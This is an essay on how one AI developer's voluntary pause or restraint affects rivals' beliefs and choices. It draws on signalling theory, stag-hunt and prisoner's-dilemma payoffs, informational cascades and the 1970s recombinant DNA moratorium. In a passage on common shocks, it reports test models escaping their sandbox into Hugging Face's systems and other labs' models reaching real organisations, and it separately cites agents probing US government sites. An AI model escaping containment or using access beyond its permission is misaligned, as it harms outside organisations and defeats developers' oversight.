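# How one AI developer's voluntary restraint affects what its rivals believe and do

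## What voluntary restraint is and what rivals can learn from it

Voluntary restraint in AI development means holding back from building, training, using or releasing a system when the developer is able to proceed and no law stops it. AI companies have withheld finished models since at least 2019. In 2026 two of the largest also slowed their training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its runs, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, delayed the start of its next one, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). How much such steps matter for safety depends a good deal on other developers. If one company stops while its rivals continue at full speed, it mainly delays itself, and the field may reach the same dangerous capability at nearly the same date.

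If a leading lab stops a large training run, citing safety and giving no date for resuming, a competitor a few months behind has to judge why it stopped and decide how to respond. The leader may have seen behaviour in its model that the competitor's next model will also show, or it may be short of chips or want good press before it lists its shares. The competitor can stop as well, go on as planned, or put more computing power into training while the leader's run is stopped. OpenAI put its competitors in roughly this position in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned run.

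### Forms of restraint and what a rival can see of them

Only practices that go beyond the law count as voluntary restraint, and a company often combines them with practices the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework also describes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A rival learns less about a company from a step the law requires, since a careless company under the same law would have to take it too.

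A pause is a halt to training, testing or internal use of a model, for a stated or open-ended period. Rivals can see little of it beyond the announcement and perhaps, months later, a gap in the release schedule. They cannot see whether the chips are idle or have moved to other work. Even the dates can be uncertain. AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI decided to halt training a few hours after a disclosure on September 25, but OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20.

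Hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that each see the other's progress only after a lag L, when the other deploys its model. A firm's full speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed g. If both firms are keeping pace with safety research and one secretly starts to race, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. With a lag of six months and g at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work.

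A company withholds a release when it keeps a finished model from the public or gives it only to selected users. A rival can check more in this case, because it can see that the model is not on sale and the selected users may talk. The rival also learns from the announcement that the ability in question is within reach, which could encourage it to hurry. The company's motive is harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models first to selected partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but a company without enough chips to serve everyone would have reason to do the same.

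A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. Companies publish their thresholds and the safeguards linked to each in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Rivals can read these promises long before any model comes near a threshold, but they cannot watch the tests that decide whether a model has reached it, and the company can rewrite its promise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in a single post that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber-attack ability and that the company would revise the framework.

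### Four ways restraint can affect a rival

A developer's decision to stop can be evidence about the technology. A developer with a more advanced model has usually seen things its competitors have not, so if it halts an expensive training run, a competitor may reasonably raise its estimate of how dangerous its own next model will be.

Restraint can also give rivals evidence about the developer's aims, strength or difficulties. A developer that hopes for restraint in return wants to offer reassurance, which means convincing a rival that it won't exploit the rival's restraint. The rival may instead conclude that the developer lacks resolve, the willingness to make sacrifices in order to compete, or suspect that it is having ordinary business problems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was considering a slowdown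 and hoped rival labs would join it. Siddiqui also reported that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A competitor could have attributed the talk of slowing down to prudence or to the shortage of computing power.

Restraint changes, besides, what a rival gains by going on. Economists call restraint a strategic complement if more of it by one actor leads the other to show more, and a strategic substitute if it leads the other to show less. Which of these describes AI labs is not obvious. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what all of them have at stake. In Gan's illustrative calibration with three labs, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize when they are level,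 and a twelve-month lead over the other two raises a lab's chance to 55 percent. So when one lab slows, its rivals' odds improve, and this pulls them two ways. A rival with better odds has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But if several labs are competing, better odds also bring it closer to an even chance of winning, where a further month of lead is worth most. Gan finds that, when N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too if

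Π / B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four more than eight times. When one lab adopts the slow pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals in the calibration slow only part of the way, and the reduction in risk is much smaller than under a rule that binds every lab.

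Finally, rivals can copy a developer's restraint. Other companies can adapt a threshold it has published, and customers and officials can ask them to do so. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, which occurs when one actor's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it. It can happen even if no one changes their view of the danger. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that well-meaning companies could use their technological lead in this way.

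### Signals and beliefs

Much of what a rival wants to know is private information, meaning something that one side knows and the other does not. For example, a person selling a used car knows how well it runs, while the buyer sees mostly its exterior. A signal is an action from which others infer the actor's private information. The seller can signal that the car is good by offering to pay for all repairs in the first year. Buyers believe this costly signal because the offer would be too expensive for the owner of a bad car.

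Bayesian updating is the rule for how far an observation should move a belief. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the observation is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose it rains one day in five, and a neighbour who reads the forecast carries an umbrella on 90 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry ones. Seeing the umbrella should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of rain from 20 percent to about 69 percent. If the neighbour carried it every day, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

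Signals separate when different kinds of actor behave differently, which lets observers tell them apart. They pool when all kinds behave alike, and observers then learn nothing. Henderson's example in *There's Nothing Wrong with Signaling* is clothing. If everyone wears the same outfit, nobody can judge wealth by dress. The used-car guarantee separates as long as only the owners of sound cars offer it.

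A pause is good evidence of serious safety concern only if a lab without such concern would be unlikely to announce one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Observers with different expectations can also interpret the same act differently. Axios reporters described OpenAI's August pause as the company blinking first, according to The Next Web, while Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises work on costly signals in *Decoding Intentions*, which describes signals as necessary even though they sometimes confuse part of their audience.

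### When a believed promise changes the best reply

Suppose the rival fully believes the leader's promise to stop. Whether that belief changes what the rival does depends on the payoffs, as two standard games show. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first and the rival's second. Higher numbers are better, and the values are only illustrative.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
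|---|---|---|
| **Leader stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the leader continues, the rival gets 1 point by continuing and 0 by stopping. If the leader stops, the rival gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping. Continuing is one point better either way, so even a sincere promise by the leader to stop gives the rival no reason to stop, although both labs would prefer 4 each to 1 each. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Because the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the entry also points out, the rival does not need any opinion about the leader.

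**Stag hunt**

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs come from *The Stag Hunt*, an introduction to the game on the forum LessWrong. The only change from the prisoner's dilemma above is that a lab that continues while the other stops now gets 2 instead of 5. If the rival thinks the leader will stop with probability p, it expects 4p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p) from continuing, so stopping is better once p exceeds one third. A promise that the rival believes raises p close to 1, which changes the rival's best reply from continuing to stopping.

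Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, recommend both lowering the trust that cooperation needs and raising the trust that companies have in each other. They note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. They add that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make its payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, because players can reward cooperation and retaliate when others don't cooperate.

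A leader's promise to stop is still hard to trust in a stag hunt. A leader that secretly plans to continue gets 2 if the rival stops and 1 if the rival continues, so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest leader. This problem also arises outside AI. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, lists war among the bad outcomes that can result when people cannot send credible signals.

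The danger of the technology strongly affects which game AI developers are in. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each lab loses 3 points to the danger if either continues, since stopping does not protect a lab from a disaster that its rival causes. Continuing alone falls from 5 to 2, continuing together from 1 to −2, and stopping alone from 0 to −3, while stopping together is still worth 4. The payoffs are now ordered as in a stag hunt. A leader's decision to stop can therefore matter even to a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival takes it as evidence of a shared danger and revises its estimate of the payoffs.

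Fudenberg and Koh find a comparable pattern in their fuller model, where a disaster ends both firms' profits and its risk depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective hazard, a single figure summarising the risk along a racing path, is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, and each firm earns more when both race than when both hold back. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both universal racing and mutual restraint can be equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. In a worked example from the middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival instead slows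 down after catching up, the leader's initial slowdown leads to a permanently safe path.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the stag hunt to states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race for superintelligence and would race only if they believed others would. They call this a trust dilemma. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that they put survival first. A government that saw little danger in racing would rank the outcomes differently.

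### The problem of proof

A rival that slows down some weeks after the leader stops may be responding to the leader. It may also have reacted to the same event as the leader, or its own project may have run late. An event that affects several actors at once is called a common shock, and observers can mistake its effects for influence between the actors.

The AI industry may have experienced a common shock in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models being tested escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations. Any of the three developers could have slowed down afterwards for its own reasons.

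The simplest way to check whether a rival slowed down in response to the leader's announcement is to compare dates. A rival that decided to slow before the announcement was not reacting to it, unless word had leaked. But outsiders usually know only when a company announced a decision, and have to guess when it was made. For OpenAI's September pause, the decision and the announcement were five days apart. If a competitor had acted in between, it would have appeared to move first, even though OpenAI had already decided to pause.

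A company's stated reasons for a delay provide a little evidence about its cause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Taken at face value, this is evidence against an accident at Anthropic as the cause, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's pauses had made a delay less harmful to Anthropic or easier to defend. A company may not want to credit a competitor in public.

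Internal documents would be much stronger evidence, because they can record what a company planned before it heard about the leader's pause. A training schedule that already had a six-week gap would suggest that the delay was coming anyway, while minutes showing that executives discussed the pause and then changed the schedule would suggest that it influenced them. Outsiders seldom see such documents unless a lawsuit, leak or official inquiry makes them public.

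When no documents show why a rival slowed down, comparing rivals can narrow the possible explanations. If a lab slows soon after the leader does, and it has had no incident of its own and shows no sign of a chip shortage or a late model, the leader's influence becomes more plausible. If only labs that had similar incidents slow, the incidents are the better explanation. The comparison is rough because few companies train frontier models and all of them hear each other's announcements. Even a lab without an incident may have been alarmed by another lab's.

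A rival that does not change pace is also hard to interpret. It may have ignored the leader, or it may have dropped a plan to speed up. In Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize worth exactly three times B, the incentives for caution and speed cancel out, so a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged even though their chances of winning have risen.

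## Stopping as evidence that something is dangerous

When a lab stops because of something it has seen in a more advanced model, its rivals have to infer what it knows from its actions. Economists first analyzed this kind of inference for teams inside firms, where a manager may know better than the staff whether a project is worth the effort, and the staff judge this by how hard the manager works on it.

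### Why followers believe an act and not a statement

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks how a leader can get rational people to follow voluntarily when the leader has reason to mislead them. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, set out the model. A team of N workers produces output worth

V = θ(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

where each e is one worker's effort and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is how productive effort turns out to be. The workers share V, and each bears the cost of his or her own effort. Their contracts can depend on V but not on θ or on anyone's effort. Since each worker receives only part of what his or her effort adds, all of them work less than would be best for the team.

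The team first fixes each member's share of the output. One member, the leader, then privately learns θ and chooses how hard to work. The others see how hard she works before choosing their own effort. If the leader just announced θ, she would always announce the highest possible value, because she gets a share of whatever the others produce. They know this, so they would ignore the announcement. Visible effort is more convincing because it is a sacrifice for the leader, and her share of the output does less to make up for it when θ is low.

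For example, suppose two workers split the output equally, effort e costs e²/2, and θ is either 0.5 (the bad state) or 1 (the good state). If both know θ, each does best with an effort of θ/2, which is 0.25 in the bad state and 0.5 in the good one. Now suppose only the leader knows θ. If the follower took an effort of 0.5 as proof of the good state, a leader in the bad state would also put in 0.5, because she would gain more from the follower's extra work than she lost by working harder herself. She stops gaining from this pretence when it requires an effort of about 0.604. In the good state, the leader therefore works that hard, the follower believes her and puts in 0.5, and the pair's output less the cost of effort is about 0.80, compared with 0.75 when both know θ. The team gains from the follower's ignorance because the leader works harder to convince the follower, and both would otherwise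 work too little.

For AI developers, θ becomes the danger of a new system, and effort becomes stopping. A lab that calls its own model alarming may gain if its rivals stop, whether or not the alarm is justified, so the rivals have reason to discount the statement. But halting its own training run is a sacrifice the lab would be reluctant to make over a danger it did not believe in. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Hermalin's workers share a single output, while a lab that stops may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

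A pause is weaker evidence of danger if the developer would have profited from it even if there were no danger. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2008), in *Economists' Perspectives on Leadership*, point out that very high pay can similarly make it harder for a chief executive to lead by example, because employees will conclude that the executive is working hard for the money.

### Informed and uninformed followers in the laboratory

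Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the theory on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Half were leaders and half were followers, and a computer paired them anonymously, with changing partners, for 18 rounds. In each round, both players chose between keeping 40 pence and contributing. Each contribution paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence. The three amounts were equally likely, the same amount applied to both contributions in a round, and the leader always knew which one applied.

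Nobody should contribute if a contribution pays each player 0 pence, and everybody should if it pays each player 60. If it pays each player 30 pence, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player who knows the amount keeps their 40 pence, because contributing it would return only 30. Yet each player would earn 60 pence if both contributed and only 40 if neither did.

The experimenters told followers the amount in half of the sessions and only the odds in the other half. They also varied whether followers saw the leader's choice before making their own. An uninformed follower who sees the leader contribute can rule out 0 pence. The remaining amounts average 45 pence, which is more than 40, so it pays to copy the leader. A leader who expects this should also contribute when the amount is 30 pence, since two contributions bring her 60.

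| | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Uninformed followers** | | |
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence | 15% | 75% |
| Followers contributing at 30 pence | 29% | 64% |
| Contributions per session, all amounts | 76.75 | 117.25 |
| **Informed followers** | | |
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence | 16% | 27% |
| Followers contributing at 30 pence | 27% | 9% |
| Contributions per session, all amounts | 86.50 | 80.75 |

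Uninformed followers who could see the leader copied 81 percent of contributions and 92 percent of refusals. Informed followers at 30 pence copied only a third of the leader's contributions, and they never contributed when the leader had refused. Seeing the leader did not significantly change total contributions when followers were informed. If followers had mainly wanted to return a favour, the leader's example should have worked about as well when they knew the amount. Potters and colleagues therefore attribute most of the example's effect to the information it gave followers.

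A competitor that has already run the same tests as the pausing lab resembles an informed follower. It will stop if its own results alarm it, and it learns little from the pause. A competitor a generation behind can learn more from it.

Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, concludes from the experiment that leaders can sometimes achieve more by telling followers less and letting them draw conclusions from the leaders' actions. For a medium-sized AI hazard, where all labs gain if all stop but each would rather continue, this would mean stopping without publishing the evidence. However, a competitor has several reasons to wonder about an unexplained pause, whereas the students could take a leader's contribution at face value because contributing at 0 pence would only have lost her money.

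But *Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002), which also tested Hermalin's theory experimentally, found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through information. Potters and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the games did. Their own game had a single equilibrium, which was efficient and gave both players equal earnings. Meidinger and Villeval's was more complicated, with several equilibria, none of them efficient, and its repeated play gave players more chance to return favours. AI companies also deal with one another repeatedly, so part of any response to a pause may be reciprocity, which can occur even if the rival has learned nothing about the danger.

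### How far a pause should move a rival's estimate

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. The leading lab has a test that gives a warning 80 percent of the time if the models are dangerous and 10 percent of the time if they are safe. The lab pauses if the test gives a warning, and only then. In 1,000 such cases, the models would be dangerous in 200, and the lab would pause in 160 of those. The models would be safe in the other 800, and the lab would pause in 80 of those. The models are therefore dangerous in 160 of the 240 cases where the lab pauses, so a pause should raise the rival's estimate from 20 percent to about 67 percent. They are dangerous in 40 of the 760 cases where the lab continues, so continuing should lower the estimate to about 5 percent.

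Labs also stop for other reasons. Suppose this one pauses 30 percent of the time when it has seen no warning, because a run has failed, chips are short or it wants the publicity. That adds 12 pauses in the dangerous cases and 216 in the safe ones. Now 172 of the 468 pauses occur in dangerous cases, so a pause raises a rival's estimate of the danger only to about 37 percent. A rival that would stop at 50 percent carries on, although it would have stopped if the lab paused only after warnings. The lab's test is equally good in both cases.

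Even a fairly low rate of pausing without a warning changes the rival's response. If the lab pauses in more than about 12 percent of the cases where it has seen no warning, the rival's estimate after a pause stays below 50 percent. Commentators' doubts about OpenAI's motives in August 2026 therefore affect how much its competitors could learn from its pause, even if the company was sincere. If the lab continues, the estimate falls to about 5 percent in both versions of the example, because in both a lab that continues has seen no warning.

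A rival can also weigh the pause against its own test results. If its own equally good test found nothing, it would put the probability of danger at about 31 percent, below the level at which it would stop, even if the lab that paused stops only when it sees a warning. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both labs use the same method, the rival's clean result is weaker evidence, because both tests may miss the same danger or raise the same false alarm.

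### A pause as news of a powerful system

Announcing a pause can encourage rivals to hurry, as withholding a release can, because the capability that makes a model dangerous often makes it useful too. A model's ability to break into well-defended networks worries its developer but would be valuable to a security company or an army. The calculation so far leaves this effect out and includes only what a pause reveals about danger.

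A pause prompted by the same test can be evidence both that a system is dangerous and that it is powerful. Suppose the rival believes that the next generation has a 40 percent chance of being very powerful, and that half of the powerful systems would be dangerous, which gives the earlier 20 percent chance of danger. Weak systems and safe powerful ones each set off a false warning 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 situations, the leader would then pause over 160 of the 200 dangerous powerful systems, 20 of the 200 safe powerful ones and 60 of the 600 weak ones. A pause therefore raises the rival's estimate of danger to 67 percent, as before, and its estimate that the system is powerful from 40 to 75 percent. A rival that expects to manage the danger better than the leader, or that cares mostly about gaining a powerful system, may speed up even though it has interpreted the pause correctly.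 In some formal models of races, better information about rivals raises the overall risk.

During the Second World War, for example, American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission to keep their results from Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for new papers, found that the leading researchers were no longer publishing, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging work on a uranium bomb. Soviet intelligence had other evidence of the Western effort. The Western physicists had stopped publishing but not researching, so Flyorov was right to infer that the work was continuing in secret.

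What a developer publishes with its pause can affect whether rivals conclude that the technology is dangerous or that it is worth pursuing. A report that a model deceived its testers describes a problem that competitors using similar methods may soon have themselves. A record score on a test of hacking skill is more evidence of what they could gain than of what could go wrong. Developers often have to disclose some of both, because it is hard to explain why a model is dangerous without saying what it can do.

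### When several labs stop in turn

If a second lab stops after the first, a third lab cannot tell from outside whether the second ran its own tests or simply followed the first. In the example where labs pause only on a warning, two pauses based on separate tests should raise the third lab's estimate of danger from 20 to 94 percent. If the second lab simply followed the first, its pause adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 67 percent, where the first pause put it.

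*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy earlier decisions, whatever his or her own information suggests. In the simplest model, people choose whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

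The first person follows their hint. The second follows their own hint if it matches the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two have made the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own hint points the other way. The third person's choice then gives no information about their hint, so the fourth person is in the same position and copies too. This cascade continues down the line, even if the choice is wrong. When each hint has a probability p = 0.75 of being right, a long line of people settles on the right choice about 81 percent of the time. One person alone would be right 75 percent of the time, so everyone else's hints add very little.

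If the best-informed person decides first, a cascade starts at once, because everyone else has reason to copy that decision. The later people would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person would then use their own information and the rest could learn from that decision too. The lab with the most advanced model is often the first to see a hazard. If its competitors defer to it completely, an industry-wide pause may depend on one company's test.

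Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little information. In the model, a public announcement can break one even if it is less informative than one person's private hint. Public information also makes people more likely to end up right in the long run. With p at 0.75, an average of one public hint per 1,000 people raises that chance from 81 to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent. Published tests by outside evaluators could correct a mistaken cascade among AI labs in the same way, whether the labs had stopped or gone ahead without good reason.

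Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that nobody's payoff depends on what the others do. A lab's payoff clearly does, since each competitor that stops leaves more of the market to those that continue. A chain of imitated pauses is therefore harder to sustain than in their model. If all the labs carry on, that doesn't prove much about what they believe either, because competition could keep them going without any cascade.

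### The lab that goes ahead alone

Imitation can spread one lab's mistake through an industry. If a hazard threatens everyone, one lab's mistake can be enough to cause harm even if no other lab copies it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

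Suppose five labs could each release a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it, and with ten labs the chance rises to 65 percent. The most optimistic lab decides the outcome for all of them, even though none is reckless. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may well have overpaid, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

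Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. One way to follow it is to treat others' restraint as evidence of danger. A lab that thinks a release is safe should ask why others that could have made the same release have held back. In the earlier example, a lab with a clean test of its own put the danger at 31 percent after one competitor had paused. If a second competitor paused based on a separate test, the lab should raise its estimate to 78 percent, despite its own clean result.

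*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, criticizes the principle by pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that past experience does not support it. Someone who acts against the general opinion may be the first to be right, and a strict rule of conformity would have delayed useful discoveries along with harmful ones. This objection is weaker when a single mistake could be irreversible, as with publishing a dangerous model's weights, because people may have no later chance to learn from it.

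Abstention is also weak evidence of danger if a lab could not have gone ahead, as when it is two years behind and has no frontier model to release. And if every lab defers to the others, their abstentions may all trace back to one judgement, as in an information cascade. The labs would do better to pool their knowledge by comparing test results directly than to guess what the others know from their behaviour. The argument also assumes good intentions. A company that continues for profit, with a fair idea of the risk to others, has not made the mistake that the principle is meant to correct.

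### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues showed a much easier way to move genes into bacteria. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

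Berg chaired the academy's committee, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published what became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until the risks were better understood. One would give bacteria an ability they did not naturally have, either to resist antibiotics or to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group advised caution, but did not ask for a halt, on experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated any harm.

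Most biologists knew less about the new methods than the signatories did. Cohen and Boyer had both signed, as had other leaders of the field, including David Baltimore and James Watson. The signatories were asking competitors to forgo experiments that they themselves could have done sooner than almost anyone else and were also forgoing. This is close to the situation in Hermalin's model, but the signatories also gave their reasons publicly, so their colleagues did not have to infer everything from their restraint.

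Laboratories in the United States and abroad complied, and Berg later said compliance was universal. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so his claim can only mean that no breach came to light. Work outside the two categories continued. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told the scientists it funded not to do the experiments, and a working party under the botanist Eric Ashby reviewed the risks. Some biologists resented the request and thought the danger was exaggerated.

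In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed to replace it with safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk of each experiment. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others, which Sydney Brenner in particular urged, were biological and relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few of the most hazardous experiments. Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the restrictions, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, but a large majority supported the final statement. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the approach into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

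The original pause honestly reflected what the best-informed scientists believed, but the danger proved smaller than they had feared. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice in that form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 onwards. Overestimating the danger did little harm because the full moratorium had lasted only about seven months.

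Historians usually attribute the compliance as much to the circumstances of the field as to the force of the warning. Few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on one another for materials. Cohen, for example, sent his plasmid, the small ring of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria, only to researchers who agreed not to use it for certain experiments. Most of the laboratories relied on grants from a few public funders, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked losing funding as well as reputation. There was also little to sell yet, and Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright stresses that scientists also wanted to keep control of the rules before legislators took an interest.

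These circumstances make it hard to tell how much the other laboratories had learned from the letter. A biologist who thought the danger was imaginary had nearly as much reason to comply as one who was frightened. The commercial stakes soon rose, and compliance became less reliable. In 1977, when several groups were competing to clone the insulin gene, researchers in San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to settle such questions early, and thought it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

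## Why the cost of restraint decides whether it is believed

The biologists who signed the Berg letter put off experiments that their colleagues knew they could have done before almost anyone else. An AI company that stops training also gives something up, but it is harder for outsiders to tell how much. The amount matters because it determines which kinds of company would be willing to stop, and therefore what a rival can conclude about one that does.

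### Spence's condition

Michael Spence analysed this kind of inference in hiring in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence assumed that education costs productive people less, in effort as well as money. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least the level of education they require and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises pay by 1. The less productive workers won't meet it if it is above 1, and the more productive will if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts applicants correctly, even though Spence assumed that education makes nobody more productive.

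For an honest sender and a pretender, write c for what the signal costs and b for what being believed is worth. The signal separates them if

c(honest) < b(honest) and c(pretender) > b(pretender)

A signal is credible when an honest sender gains by sending it and a pretender would lose by sending it, even if everyone believed it. High cost alone isn't enough, since neither kind of sender will send a signal that would ruin them both.

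Suppose a rival does not know whether a lab is cautious or cares only about its lead. A lab that cares only about its lead gains more from being thought cautious, because it would get further ahead while its rivals relaxed.

| | Cautious lab | Lab that cares only for its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 6 | 8 |
| Cost of a six-week delay | 4 | 9 |
| Net gain from six weeks | 2 | −1 |
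| Cost of a two-week delay | 1.33 | 3 |
| Net gain from two weeks, if believed | 4.67 | 5 |

Rivals can take a six-week delay as proof of caution because only the cautious lab would make one. If they also accepted a two-week delay as proof, the lab that cares only about its lead would make one too, so rivals can't tell the two labs apart by a delay that short. If a lab's losses rise in proportion to the length of the delay, the lab that cares only about its lead would accept a delay of up to about five weeks and two days, and the cautious lab would accept up to nine weeks. A convincing delay has to fall between those lengths, and the cautious lab has no reason to go much beyond the lower one.

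A delay can cost a lab less than its length suggests. If a chip shortage would have held up the run for four weeks anyway, a six-week delay costs either lab only the two extra weeks, and a rival that knows about the shortage learns nothing from the delay. Rewards can also offset the cost. If customers or investors favoured labs that delay, a reward worth more than 1 in the example would make the lab that cares only about its lead delay for six weeks too.

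Rivals also have to estimate these costs from outside. CSET warns that companies may judge a signal's costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. A foreign ministry might see as trivial a six-week delay that the lab's investors consider a disaster.

### Signals and indices

A few years before Spence, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked what makes conduct hard to fake. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he distinguished signals from indices. He used "signal" more narrowly than economists do, for something whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A government can send the same note whether or not it means what it writes. An index is something that observers believe is tied to the actor's real abilities or intentions, so it carries some evidence of its own.

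An announced pause is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the electricity that a company's data centres draw is an index of how hard it is training. Jervis pointed out that actors can also manipulate indices once they know which ones others watch. A lab that expects rivals to study its power use could move the training run to rented chips and let its own stand idle. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists a related problem for AI developers: the meaning of a signal can shift over time in response to perverse incentives. If companies began to receive praise for idle chips, more of them would find ways to display idle chips.

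### Tying hands and sinking costs

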